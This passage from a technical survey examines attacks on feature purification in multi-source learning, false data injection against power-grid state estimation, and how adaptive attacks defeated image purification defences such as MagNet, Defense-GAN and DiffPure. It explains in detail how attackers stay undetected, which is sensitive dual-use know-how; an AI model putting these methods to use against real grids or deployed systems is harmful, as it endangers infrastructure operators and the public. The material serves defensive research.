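The residual test, projection and purification all fail against on-manifold corruption, in which an attacker replaces the original vector with another on the manifold. Because the false vector is already consistent with every block, purification returns it unchanged and the classifier receives the attacker's features.

An attacker can make false features fit the manifold by misreporting a private factor that no other source observes, or by making several sources agree on a different valid vector. The attacker can also keep the corruption small enough that the reconstruction error stays within the tolerance δ.

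### A small example

Suppose two sources each measure t and a third measures s, so uncorrupted vectors have the form (t, t, s). The true values are t = 2 and s = 5. The server has a perfect linear autoencoder and accepts reconstruction errors up to δ = 0.2.

| Corruption | Vector received | Reconstruction error | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2, 5) | 0 | – |
| Source 2 sends 7 | (2, 7, 5) | 5 | Yes |
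| Source 3 sends 9 | (2, 2, 9) | 0 | No |
| Sources 1 and 2 both send 7 | (7, 7, 5) | 0 | No |
| Source 2 sends 2.2 | (2, 2.2, 5) | 0.2 | No |

When source 3 sends 9, the received vector is exactly what honest sources would send if s were 9. No algorithm given only this vector can distinguish the two cases, however good its model of the manifold. The attacker also doesn't need to know anything about the other sources.

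Most real blocks mix shared and private factors. If source 3 measures both the shared factor t and the private factor s, its correct block is (2, 5). Suppose it sends (3, 9) instead. Setting s to 9 adds nothing to the purification objective, so purification only has to choose the t that minimises 2|t − 2| + |t − 3|. This gives t = 2 and a purified block of (2, 9), which corrects the shared factor but keeps the false private one. The server could discard the whole block after finding the disagreement, but it would then have no information about s. A careful attacker would avoid the disagreement by sending (2, 9) from the start.

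To leave no residual, a coordinated attacker must control every block in which the honest and false vectors differ. The attacker can need fewer sources to mislead a server that tries to correct errors by counting disagreements. In the earlier example with one shared factor, this takes three false sources instead of five.

Redundancy can help the attacker coordinate. The attacker can add the same valid difference to any honest vector if the manifold is flat, but on a curved manifold the right change depends on the current case, as when false compasses have to agree on a new heading. A corrupted source still has its own honest block, though. If the attacker can infer the shared factors from that block, it can predict what the honest sources will send, using the same relations the server uses to predict a false source's block.

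Corruption within the tolerance usually does less damage. When source 2 sends 2.2, the autoencoder's output has t = 2.1, which is off by only 0.1. The error can be much larger if a factor barely affects the other sources. Suppose honest readings have the form (t, t + 0.01s, s), and the honest vector is (2, 2.05, 5). If source 3 sends 15, the second reading should rise to 2.15, but the mismatch of 0.1 is well within the tolerance, so the attacker triples s without being detected. Such a factor is therefore private in practice, even though the manifold links it to the other sources.

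### False data in power grids

Engineers studied this problem in power grids long before anyone applied autoencoders to it. A grid's control centre receives readings from many meters and uses them to estimate the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each bus, a point where power lines meet. In the simplified linear model that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed, the readings are

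z = Hx + η,

where x is the list of n state variables, H is a known matrix with one row for each of the m meters, and η is measurement noise. H corresponds to U in the earlier sections, and x to the list of factors. The control centre estimates the state by weighted least squares,

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It raises an alarm if the residual length ‖z − Hx̂‖₂ exceeds a threshold τ, which it chooses to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

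Now suppose that an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for some nonzero list of changes c. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimated state has moved by c, but the residual is the same as before. If the uncorrupted readings would not have raised an alarm, the false ones won't either, however large c is. Two of the undetected attacks in the small example have this form. Changing s from 5 to 9 corresponds to c = (0, 4), and changing t from 2 to 7 corresponds to c = (5, 0).

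The attacker can alter only the meters under their control, so the attack vector a must be zero everywhere else. Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that controlling any m − n + 1 meters is enough for some undetectable attack. They also search five standard test grids for attacks that use as few meters as possible.

| Test grid | State variables | Meters | Enough, whichever meters they are | Enough, if the attacker chooses them |
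|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 8 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 14 buses | 13 | 54 | 42 | 4 |
| 30 buses | 29 | 112 | 84 | 4 |
| 118 buses | 117 | 490 | 374 | 4 |
| 300 buses | 299 | 1,122 | 824 | 4 |

Four well-chosen false meters can escape detection in the largest grid, even though it has 823 more meters than state variables. This is possible because each bus connects to only a few others, so H is mostly zeros, and the column for one state variable has only four nonzero entries. A bus at the end of a single line would produce such a column if its voltage angle affected only the power entering the grid at that bus and at its neighbour, and the flow measured at each end of the line. The minimum distance of this system is therefore at most 4, so the control centre cannot guarantee that it will detect every set of four false meters or correct every set of two.

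An attack is harder when the attacker cannot choose which meters to control. With control of a random 30% of the meters, an undetectable attack existed in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and 10% on the 118-bus grid. Making specific changes also takes more meters than making arbitrary ones. Changing one chosen state variable without changing any others took a median of at most 10 meters in every test grid, and changing up to ten chosen variables in the 300-bus grid took at most 140.

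These results assume that the attacker knows H, which depends on how the grid is connected and on the electrical properties of its lines, and can alter meter readings before they reach the state estimator. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), a longer version of the same work, emphasises that these conditions are hard to meet. Maintenance and equipment failures often change the grid's configuration, control centres guard that information closely, and many meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice that something is wrong. The linear model is less accurate in large grids, which may limit the effect of attacks based on it. But keeping H secret gives only partial protection, because an attacker who observes enough past readings may be able to estimate the subspace from them, much as a server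 learns a manifold from clean examples.

The 2011 version also covers attacks that exploit the tolerance for measurement error. If a is not exactly of the form Hc, and c is the change it causes in the estimate, the triangle inequality gives

‖z + a − H(x̂ + c)‖₂ ≤ ‖z − Hx̂‖₂ + ‖a − Hc‖₂.

If the honest readings have a residual of 0.6τ, the attacker can depart from a perfect attack by up to 0.4τ without raising an alarm. In simulations, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that an attacker who could not carry out the exact attack could still introduce errors this way. The effect was greater in large grids, and some state variables were much more exposed than others. Such differences in exposure would be expected if some variables affect the other readings only weakly, like s in the example with the reading t + 0.01s.

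### Protecting selected meters

One response is to prevent the attacker from changing some readings. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set contains n meters whose rows of H are linearly independent, so they determine the whole state by themselves.

To prove this, let H_P contain the rows of H for the protected meters. An undetectable attack Hc must leave those meters unchanged, so H_P c = 0. If the protected rows include a basic set, the only solution is c = 0, so there is no attack. If they do not, some nonzero c satisfies H_P c = 0, and the attack Hc changes only unprotected meters. An attacker who controls all the unprotected meters can carry it out.

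In the 300-bus grid, a basic set has 299 of the 1,122 meters, about 27%. Protecting them all is still a demanding requirement, because they would be enough to estimate the state without any of the others. The paper also considers checking selected state variables independently, which reduces the attacker's freedom in the same way.

A grid operator may have to start with only partial protection. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) proposes a fast greedy algorithm for choosing which measurements to protect, and another for placing secure phasor measurement units, which are more advanced meters. Both algorithms showed benefits in simulations on the standard test grids.

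The same reasoning applies to features from several sources. In the example (t, t, s), the server would have to protect source 3 and one of the other two. If every source has a private factor, as in both of the earlier four-source designs, the server would have to protect every source, and feature recovery would then be unnecessary. A server whose budget is too limited for this needs some way to decide which private factors matter most.

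### False features that resemble another class

The power-grid results assume a known linear subspace. *RIP* tested the case where the server has to learn a manifold from data. The tests used three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and Imagenette) and two financial ones (Give-Me-Some-Credit and Bank Marketing), with either one false source out of four or several out of eight. Its method adapts masked prediction, which *VFLIP* used against backdoors, to defend against attacks at prediction time.

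One of the attacks was feature flipping. The other, LR-BA, produces a false block that resembles those of a target class. The attacker uses a small set of additional data to learn which features in its own block indicate that class, then sends a block that strongly indicates it.

*CoPur* was vulnerable to LR-BA in most of these scenarios, while masked prediction withstood both attacks. *RIP* suggests this is because features typical of the target class may lie on the manifold the autoencoder learned.

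This explanation is incomplete because a block can look normal by itself and still conflict with the others. If honest sources often sent this combination of blocks, masked prediction should have failed too. It succeeded, which suggests that the false blocks did conflict with the honest ones and that *CoPur*'s autoencoder accepted the combination anyway. The learned manifold may therefore have been larger than the true one.

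An autoencoder whose code is too long can reproduce false features instead of correcting them. Suppose three sources all measure t, so uncorrupted vectors have the form (t, t, t), but the server uses a two-number code. The autoencoder might learn to rebuild every vector of the form (a, a, b), since this includes all the training data. It would then rebuild (2, 2, 9) without error, because it can copy the 9 into its code. A masked network, given only the first two readings, predicts 2 for the third, which conflicts with the reported 9. With a one-number code, purification would also have corrected the 9.

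If this is what happened, the weakness is in how *CoPur* learns the manifold, and a shorter code might reduce it. Masked prediction cannot solve the problem of private factors. Suppose s varies evenly between 0 and 10 and no other source provides information about it. The best prediction is always 5, and honest readings differ from it by 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The threshold *VFLIP* uses for most datasets, the mean plus two standard deviations, would then be about 5.4. The server would accept any value from 0 to 10, including a false 9, but it would reject a reading of 20, which a linear autoencoder would rebuild without error.

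The test is fairly weak evidence. *RIP* is a four-page conference paper from the team behind *VFLIP*, which had an interest in showing that masked prediction works better than purification. It reports that its method raised robust accuracy by an average factor of 18 compared with a server with no defence, not compared with *CoPur*. An average of ratios can also be misleading when some starting values are very low. An increase from 2% to 72% is a factor of 36, while an increase from 40% to 80% is a factor of 2. An independent test that varied the code length in *CoPur* would show whether purification itself or the choice of autoencoder was responsible.

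### Reusing honest features

An attacker may be able to reuse genuine features instead of constructing a false block. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a replay attack in which a dishonest organisation saves its features from cases that the joint model confidently assigned to the desired class. It later sends them in place of the features for another case. For example, a financial company could send a bank the features of a creditworthy customer when the bank asks about someone else. Because the values are authentic, a check for unusual numbers within the block may not flag them.

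The server can detect a replayed block only through its relations with the other blocks. If the sources are independent, no such relations exist, and the joined vector stays on the manifold. If the sources share factors, the saved block will usually contain the wrong values of those factors for the new case. The attacker could look for a saved block that matches the honest ones, but such matches become rarer as the sources share more factors.

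Qiu and colleagues point out that with only two parties, the server cannot identify the dishonest one even if it detects a conflict. *RVFR* faced the same limit with two sources.

Qiu and colleagues also developed an attack that generates stronger features than the saved ones, and combined both attacks with poisoning during training. An organisation with only 10% of the features then achieved a success rate of nearly 90% on a two-class task. That figure overstates the danger to a system whose training is protected from poisoning, since poisoning made the model more sensitive to the attacker's features. They tried two countermeasures, transforming the inputs and dropout, which randomly removes some values. Both had limited effect and usually made the model less accurate, but neither is a feature-recovery method.

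### When one source controls the prediction

The damage from an undetected false block depends on how strongly the classifier responds to it. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, studied an extreme case, in which one party's input makes everyone else's almost irrelevant. They call this an adversarial dominating input. If the attacker holds x_A and the other parties hold x_B, an input x_A* is dominating when

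Var over x_B of f(x_A*, x_B) ≤ ε,

where f is the joint model's output, x_B varies over the other parties' normal inputs, and ε is small.

Suppose a simple classifier adds a score from each of two parties and converts the total score, s, into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The honest party's scores range from −2 to 2. If the attacker's score is 0, the probability ranges from 0.12 to 0.88, depending on the honest party's score. If the attacker's score is 10, the probability is always above 0.999, so the honest party's data make no practical difference.

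Such inputs can also be profitable, because some joint systems pay each organisation according to how much its data contributed to a prediction. A party that dominates the result could collect most of the reward.

Pang and colleagues tested whether ordinary attacks have the same effect by comparing dominating inputs with universal perturbations, which are fixed changes designed to make a model misclassify many different images. On joint models trained on handwritten digits, the universal perturbations caused errors about 90% of the time, but none of the resulting inputs reached the 95% level on a measure of dominance, compared with more than 33.9% of inputs from their own method. An attack can therefore cause many errors without giving one party lasting control over the prediction.

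They also searched three kinds of joint system for dominating inputs and found 2,320 in 92 hours. The systems used logistic regression, neural networks and a model that answers questions about images. To make dominating inputs, the attacker needs a small set of realistic data to use as the other party's inputs.

These results show that a joint model can give one source too much influence, but not that every dominating input would survive purification. Purification might correct a block with extreme values for a shared factor, because that block would conflict with the blocks from honest parties, but a block that dominates through a private factor would survive. Pang and colleagues note that most real systems of this kind have two parties, and at most four, so there may be few honest parties whose blocks could reveal a conflict.

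### Choosing which sources to corrupt

The experiments with *CoPur* fixed the false sources in advance, but a real attacker might be able to choose them. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can intercept messages between the sources and the server but can alter only C of the M connections. The attacker doesn't know the models or the honest features but receives the server's predictions.

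The attacker's choice of C sources resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible set of C sources is one machine, and its payout is the share of attacked cases in which the attack succeeds. There are 120 ways to choose three sources from ten, and 161,700 ways to choose three from 100. The attacker has to balance trying new sets against returning to those that have worked well.

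Yao and colleagues reduce the search by concentrating on "competitive" sets, whose best results so far suggest that they could be better than the current favourite. They measure performance by regret, the total success lost compared with attacking the best set from the start. For N sets, of which K are competitive, the expected regret after T rounds is at most of the order

(N − K) × O(1) + K × O(log T).

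The attacker therefore loses only a limited amount on each uncompetitive set, however long the attack lasts. For competitive sets, the amount grows slowly, with log T, which only doubles when the attack goes from 1,000 rounds to a million. In all the paper's experiments, the method found the most damaging set faster than the alternatives tested.

The corruption in this attack also has a size limit, unlike in *CoPur*. Each feature can change by at most a fraction β of the range of values in the corrupted blocks. If those values run from −1 to 3 and β = 0.3, no feature can move by more than 1.2. The limit models the effect of a simple server check for extreme values, so a corrupted block can still pass such a check.

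These findings make average results over random or convenient sets of false sources less reassuring. Liu, Xie and colleagues state their main theorem for every possible set of q false sources, which is the right standard when the attacker can choose the set. If the server purifies its features, an attacker will tend to fail when corrupting shared factors and succeed when corrupting influential private ones. The attacker could learn this difference from the predictions alone, without knowing why some sources are more useful than others. The server could slow this learning by returning only a label instead of a probability for each class, or by limiting repeated queries about the same case.

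### How much harm can the attacker still do?

Feature recovery still restricts the attacker, even when it can't identify the false source. To avoid detection, the complete vector must lie on the manifold and agree with the honest blocks. If G is the set of honest sources, the remaining choices are

S = {p on the manifold : pᵢ = hᵢ for every i in G}.

An undetected attack cannot change the prediction if the classifier gives every vector in S the same label. If the labels differ, the attacker may be able to choose which one the classifier outputs. Allowing some reconstruction error makes S somewhat larger, especially in directions where the sources share little information.

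Suppose the server in the first example issues a warning whenever 3t + s is greater than 10, and rejects any s outside the normal range of 0 to 3. Sources 1 and 2 report t correctly, but source 3 is false.

| True value of t | Possible values of 3t + s | Can source 3 change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 to 9 | No, there is never a warning |
| 3 | 9 to 12 | Yes |
| 4 | 12 to 15 | No, there is always a warning |

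Source 3 controls the prediction only when t is between 7/3 and 10/3. If t is spread evenly between 0 and 5, this happens in 20% of cases. The server can never recover s, but in the other 80% the error makes no difference to the prediction. Without the range check, source 3 could force or prevent a warning in every case.

This measure is closely related to Pang and colleagues' definition of a dominating input, which considers how much the prediction varies with the honest blocks when the attacker's block is fixed. The measure here reverses the roles, fixing the honest blocks and varying the attacker's.

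A server could estimate this exposure before an attack. For each clean test case, it could replace one source's block with blocks recorded in other cases where the remaining sources sent similar features, and count how often the label changes. Repeating this for each source and for small groups of sources would show where the system is most vulnerable. The estimate would probably be too low, because an attacker could construct false blocks that are not among the recorded ones.

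Confining the attacker to S also requires the honest sources to have enough weight. When several false sources coordinate, purification can select a false vector that disagrees with the honest blocks, and the attacker is then no longer restricted to S. Rejecting any vector with a large residual is safer, but it lets the attacker stop the server from making predictions at all.

Training the classifier to rely less on private factors would reduce the harm further, but it would also sacrifice some useful information. People usually add a source because it provides information that the others lack and therefore cannot check. A payment company, for example, is useful to a bank because it knows things about a customer that the bank does not. If that knowledge often decides the outcome, the bank needs protection at the source, such as secure hardware or the audits that Huang and colleagues proposed.

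## Why has the same assumption failed to protect single images?

Researchers have used the manifold assumption for longer, but with less success, to defend single images. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, which is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers hoped that natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold and perturbed images lie off it, so that projecting them onto the manifold would remove the perturbation.

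For example, suppose images have two pixels, natural images always have the form (t, 0), and a classifier chooses a label by the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. The weight of 10 does no harm on natural images, because their second pixel is zero, so training gives no reason to reduce it. The image (1, 0) scores 1, but lowering its second pixel by 0.11 makes the score −0.1 and changes the label. Projection sets the second pixel back to zero, so the attacker has to lower the first pixel by more than 1, a change about ten times as large.

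Projection succeeds here because the server knows the line exactly and the classifier is right everywhere on it. Neither is true of photographs.

### MagNet

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained autoencoders on natural images. A detector uses them to reject any image with a large reconstruction error, and a reformer replaces each remaining image with its reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, additional detectors compare the classifier's output before and after reconstruction.

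One of the strongest attacks then known reduced an undefended classifier to 0% accuracy. With MagNet, the system rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of attacked handwritten digits and 93.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. But the attacker did not know about MagNet's autoencoders. When Meng and Chen designed the attack against a known reformer, used without detectors, accuracy again fell to about zero.

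They responded by training eight autoencoders and picking one at random at test time, so that an attacker could not know which one to target. An attack designed for one autoencoder usually failed against the others, where accuracy stayed above 90%. Average accuracy was about 81%, which the random choice explains. The server picks the attacked autoencoder one time in eight, and seven eighths of 93% is about 81%.

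However, an attacker can target many autoencoders at once. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders and searched for perturbations that worked against all of them. The resulting images also fooled the defender's separately trained autoencoders 99% of the time on digits and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The average perturbation length rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, so MagNet made the attack somewhat more conspicuous but did not stop it.

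Even an attacker unaware of MagNet could do better than the original tests suggested. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective against perturbations that keep the sum of absolute changes small than against those that keep the Euclidean length small.

### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN replaces the autoencoder with a search. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generator G on natural images and used the same kind of search as Bora and colleagues. For each received image x, the server looks for the code z that minimises

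‖G(z) − x‖₂²,

using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. It then classifies G(z) instead of x.

On the MNIST digits, one classifier scored 98.8% and 98.9% under two attacks by an attacker who knew the whole defence, compared with 21.7% and 14.1% without the defence. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the robustness to the search loop, because the attacker has to trace each pixel's effect through 200 steps of gradient descent.

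Their other results give reason to doubt that the attack was strong enough. They also tested an attacker who had no access to the classifier and designed perturbations on a substitute model, using the same type of attack and the same limit on each pixel's change.

| Dataset | Accuracy, attacker knows everything | Accuracy, attacker uses a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 91.4–93.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 47.9–58.6% |

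Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. On both datasets, the attacker with less knowledge did more damage. A well-designed attack with full knowledge should do at least as much damage, because an attacker who knows everything can also build a substitute. The search loop probably gave misleading gradients, so the full-knowledge attack missed damaging perturbations.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) confirmed the weakness in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found images within the generator's range that looked like the originals but received wrong labels. An exact projection would leave such images unchanged, but Defense-GAN's inexact search changed them. They therefore built another attack that replaces the gradient of the search with a simple approximation, and it succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. Defense-GAN kept some robustness on simple digits,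 though far less than the 98.9% originally reported.

### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (2019) uses a simpler model of natural images. It treats an image as a matrix with approximately low rank, so a few patterns of rows and columns can reproduce most of it. According to *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the server sets randomly chosen pixels to zero, estimates the whole matrix from the rest, and classifies the result. It also trains the classifier on images rebuilt this way.

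In the original tests, ME-Net consistently improved on earlier defences, including when attackers had full knowledge of the model. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented ME-Net and twelve other published defences with attacks tailored to each one.

One weakness of the low-rank assumption is that a perturbation can also have low rank. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel's brightness by 8/255 of the full range, alternating between brighter and darker in a checkerboard pattern. This perturbation has rank one, so a low-rank reconstruction can preserve it. Dropping random pixels does not reliably remove it either, because matrix completion can restore the pattern from the remaining pixels.

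### DiffPure

A more powerful approach relies on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. In DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, the server mixes the received image x with random noise η,

x_t = √α x + √(1 − α) η,

and then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The added noise should drown out the perturbation, and the model should restore a natural image. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, while too much destroys details that identify the object.

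Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure performed much better than earlier defences under strong adaptive attacks, but acknowledged that it was slow and could not handle colour corruptions.

Such a defence is hard to test because the attacker has to compute gradients through many denoising steps and average them over the random noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) analysed the existing tests and recommended a more reliable procedure. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) added a loss at intermediate denoising steps and computed gradients in segments. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) then used full gradients, with more attack steps and more random samples per step.

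Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further errors in the gradient code of earlier attacks. They also objected to purifying each attacked image only once. If an image fools the classifier after one purification in ten, a single test will probably count it as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Kassis et al. therefore purified each image ten times and counted the defence as robust only if all ten predictions were right. They also tested a majority vote over the ten, which makes the defence stronger.

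| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original result of Nie and colleagues | 71.29% |
| Procedure of Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| Attack in *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten purifications | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack, majority of 128 | 3.13% |

The rows differ in their test images and details of the defence, so comparisons between neighbouring rows are only approximate. The low-frequency attack in the last row also limits a measure of how different two images look, rather than the change to each pixel. It passes its changes through smoothing filters, so neighbouring pixels change together and the noise hides the perturbation less well. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the same attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero with all three classifiers tested.

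Testing with incorrect gradients can make a defence look much more robust than it is, as happened with MimicDiffusion. This newer variant starts from pure noise and uses the received image only to guide the denoising. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had omitted the gradients that pass through the guidance. When they included these gradients, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% when every purification had to give the right answer.

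### What do the newest tests leave standing?

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, also found that a version of DiffPure scored 0% under the low-frequency attack. But two methods that adjust the received image by gradient descent did much better. The earlier one, AAOpt, minimises

−log p(x) − λ log q(x − x_adv),

where x_adv is the received image and x is the estimate of the original. The first term measures how natural the estimate looks to a diffusion model. The second measures how plausible the difference between the two images is as an adversarial perturbation. This resembles the purification of features from several sources, which also divides the received vector into an honest part and corruption. For images, however, a learned model of typical perturbations replaces the assumption that most blocks are untouched.

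The newer method, TARO-2-AA, combines estimates of the clean image at two noise levels. On CIFAR-10, it scored 90.1% under the low-frequency attack, compared with 85.4% for AAOpt. Under an attack that followed the full purification process, it scored 87.5%, compared with 85.5% for AAOpt.

Some details of these tests are encouraging. Images designed to attack DiffPure were less effective against TARO-2-AA than images designed to attack TARO-2-AA itself, as one would expect. Defense-GAN had failed this kind of check. TARO also treats part of its calculation as fixed, which could have hidden useful gradients from the attacker, but robust accuracy fell by less than two percentage points when that part was no longer fixed.

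The high scores are promising but come with no guarantee, and the evidence is still thin. The low-frequency test used 64 images and the full-process test used 128, and the same two researchers developed both methods. The model of perturbations was also trained on generated attacks, so it might fail against an unfamiliar one. Without that model, TARO's two-level version scored 88.3% under the main attack, which approximated the gradient, but only 71.1% under the attack on the full process. An independent test would be especially valuable because the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison scored only 66.0% under the main attack.

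### The perturbation leaves no pixel untouched

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and attackers in these tests can typically change each by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. For a linear classifier with weights wⱼ, the largest effect of such a perturbation on the score is

(8/255) × Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

If the weights have an average size of 0.01, many tiny changes can together move the score by 0.96, whereas changing one number across its whole range would move it by only about 0.01.

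Cutting the image into ten blocks would not help. The recovery theorems for separate sources require a majority of the blocks to be uncorrupted, but here all ten would be corrupted, so even the original image would not match any of the received blocks.

Projection still provides a weak bound. If l is the original image, e is the perturbation, and p is the point on the manifold nearest to l + e, then p is no farther from l + e than l is. The triangle inequality gives

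‖p − l‖₂ ≤ 2‖e‖₂.

A change of 8/255 in each of an image's 3,072 numbers has a length of about 1.74, so the projected image could be up to 3.5 from the original. Unlike the bounds in the theorems for separate sources, this one grows with the corruption and does not rule out projection making the error worse.

Random noise alone does not solve the problem either. If pixels range from −1 to 1, the perturbation changes each number by 0.063. If the server uses α = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 in each number, about five times the perturbation. But the noise largely cancels when the classifier sums over many pixels, while the attacker chooses changes that reinforce each other. If all the classifier's weights have the same size, the perturbation moves the score by about ten times the standard deviation of the noise's effect. The diffusion model therefore has to detect and remove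 a pattern that the noise has not hidden.

### The learned manifold differs from the true one

Some of these defences approximate the manifold very loosely. MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 never reduces the size of the image. Each hidden layer has three values per position, or 3,072 in total, which is as many as the image has and far more than the 13 to 26 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated. Training may make the network less likely to copy every perturbation, but its structure does not prevent it from doing so.

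Requiring an image to be low-rank also leaves the attacker many ways to change it. A 32 × 32 matrix of rank 5 has 5 × (32 + 32 − 5) = 295 degrees of freedom, and most such matrices do not look like photographs. The attacker can therefore change an image in ways that photographs do not vary, and the classifier may misclassify the result because its training data contain nothing similar.

Samangouei and colleagues also found that more search steps improved Defense-GAN's accuracy on natural images but, beyond a certain number, reduced its accuracy under attack, because the generator began to reproduce some of the perturbation. A generator can instead be too restrictive and fail to reproduce some natural images, which lowers accuracy even without an attack.

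### The attacker can target the purifier

If g is the purifier and f is the classifier, the defended system is f(g(x)). An attacker who knows both can treat them as one larger classifier and look for images that it mislabels. Meng and Chen made this point about their own defence in 2017.

The purifier can even amplify a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tested APE-GAN, another defence that uses a trained network to move images back towards the manifold. The average distance from the originals was 4.3 for the attacked images and 5.8 after purification. Purification also made faint lines in the attacked images more visible.

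Kassis and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with diffusion models. The theory behind DiffPure assumes that each denoising step follows the distribution of natural images, but a neural network produces each step, and the attacker can influence that network through its input. They prove that a standard gradient attack in effect optimises the whole denoising process, not just the final classification. The proof does not guarantee that the attack will succeed, but in their experiments it usually does.

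### Classifiers make mistakes on the manifold

Even a perfect projection would not correct the classifier's mistakes on natural images. Meng and Chen excluded these by counting an image as adversarial only if it did not occur naturally, but such mistakes are common. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) reports that one network mislabelled about 27% of ordinary CIFAR-100 test images. A model of natural images gave almost the same range of probabilities to the correctly and incorrectly classified images, so typical images were not much safer from misclassification.

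An attacker needs a mistake close to a particular image, which is a stronger requirement than finding an ordinary test error. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied this using artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. They trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no mistakes on millions of random test points, but the researchers searched along the spheres and found misclassified points close to typical correctly classified ones.

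Geometry explains why rare mistakes can be close to almost everything. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, a set of mistakes covering a share μ of the surface is farthest from the other points on average when it forms a single round cap. For large n, the average distance from a random point to this cap is about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and mistakes on 1% of the sphere, the distance is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Two random points are about 1.41 apart. Even if only one point in a million is wrong, the average distance to a mistake is at most about 0.21.

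This effect is weaker on a low-dimensional manifold. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, a point is on average about 0.5 away from a cap containing 1% of the surface. Mistakes can therefore be farther away when the dimension is low, but a classifier can still have mistakes scattered much closer.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) ran a similar test on images. They searched for small changes to a generator's input code instead of the pixels, so the resulting images stayed on the manifold. Ordinary attacks tended to leave the manifold, which supports part of the original hope, but attacks restricted to the manifold also found misclassified images. Training on these images improved accuracy on normal test images, as expected if they were ordinary mistakes that the test set had missed.

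Projection cannot repair such images because they contain nothing unnatural to remove. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) likewise notes that attacks produced by a generative model may defeat Defense-GAN because they do not rely on a separate perturbation.

### When concentrated data do give a guarantee

These failures do not make robust classification impossible. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in regions of very small volume, as data near a low-dimensional manifold are. If the regions for different classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. The theorem does not imply that projection followed by an ordinary network will produce one.

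The same researchers later extended the theory to sparse perturbations, which change a few pixels by any amount. Their classifier uses boxes, each of which belongs to a class and specifies a range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the classifier chooses the class of the nearest box. Changing k pixels changes each distance by at most k. If the nearest box is at distance 10 and the nearest box of any other class is at distance 31, changing ten pixels could raise the first distance to at most 20 and lower the second to no less than 21, so the label would stay the same.

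This guarantee resembles the one for counting false blocks, because in both cases the attacker can make large changes in only a few places. It does not require the server to restore the original image.

Diffusion models can also be part of a defence with guarantees. Kassis and colleagues mention work that combines them with randomized smoothing, though it covers only small perturbations and needs thousands of samples per image. If a classifier gives the same label with probability p > 0.5 under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58, well below the distance of 1.74 that an attacker can reach by changing every number in the image by 8/255. The guarantee comes from the noise and holds even if the diffusion model is poor. A better diffusion model helps the classifier recognise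 noisy images, which increases p and therefore the radius.

### Which lessons carry over to separate sources?

When an attacker controls only a few sources, the perturbation cannot spread to the other sources' blocks. The problem of spread-out perturbations returns, however, when one cause affects every source. If several cameras view the same object, for example, an attacker who alters the object changes every camera's block without compromising any camera.

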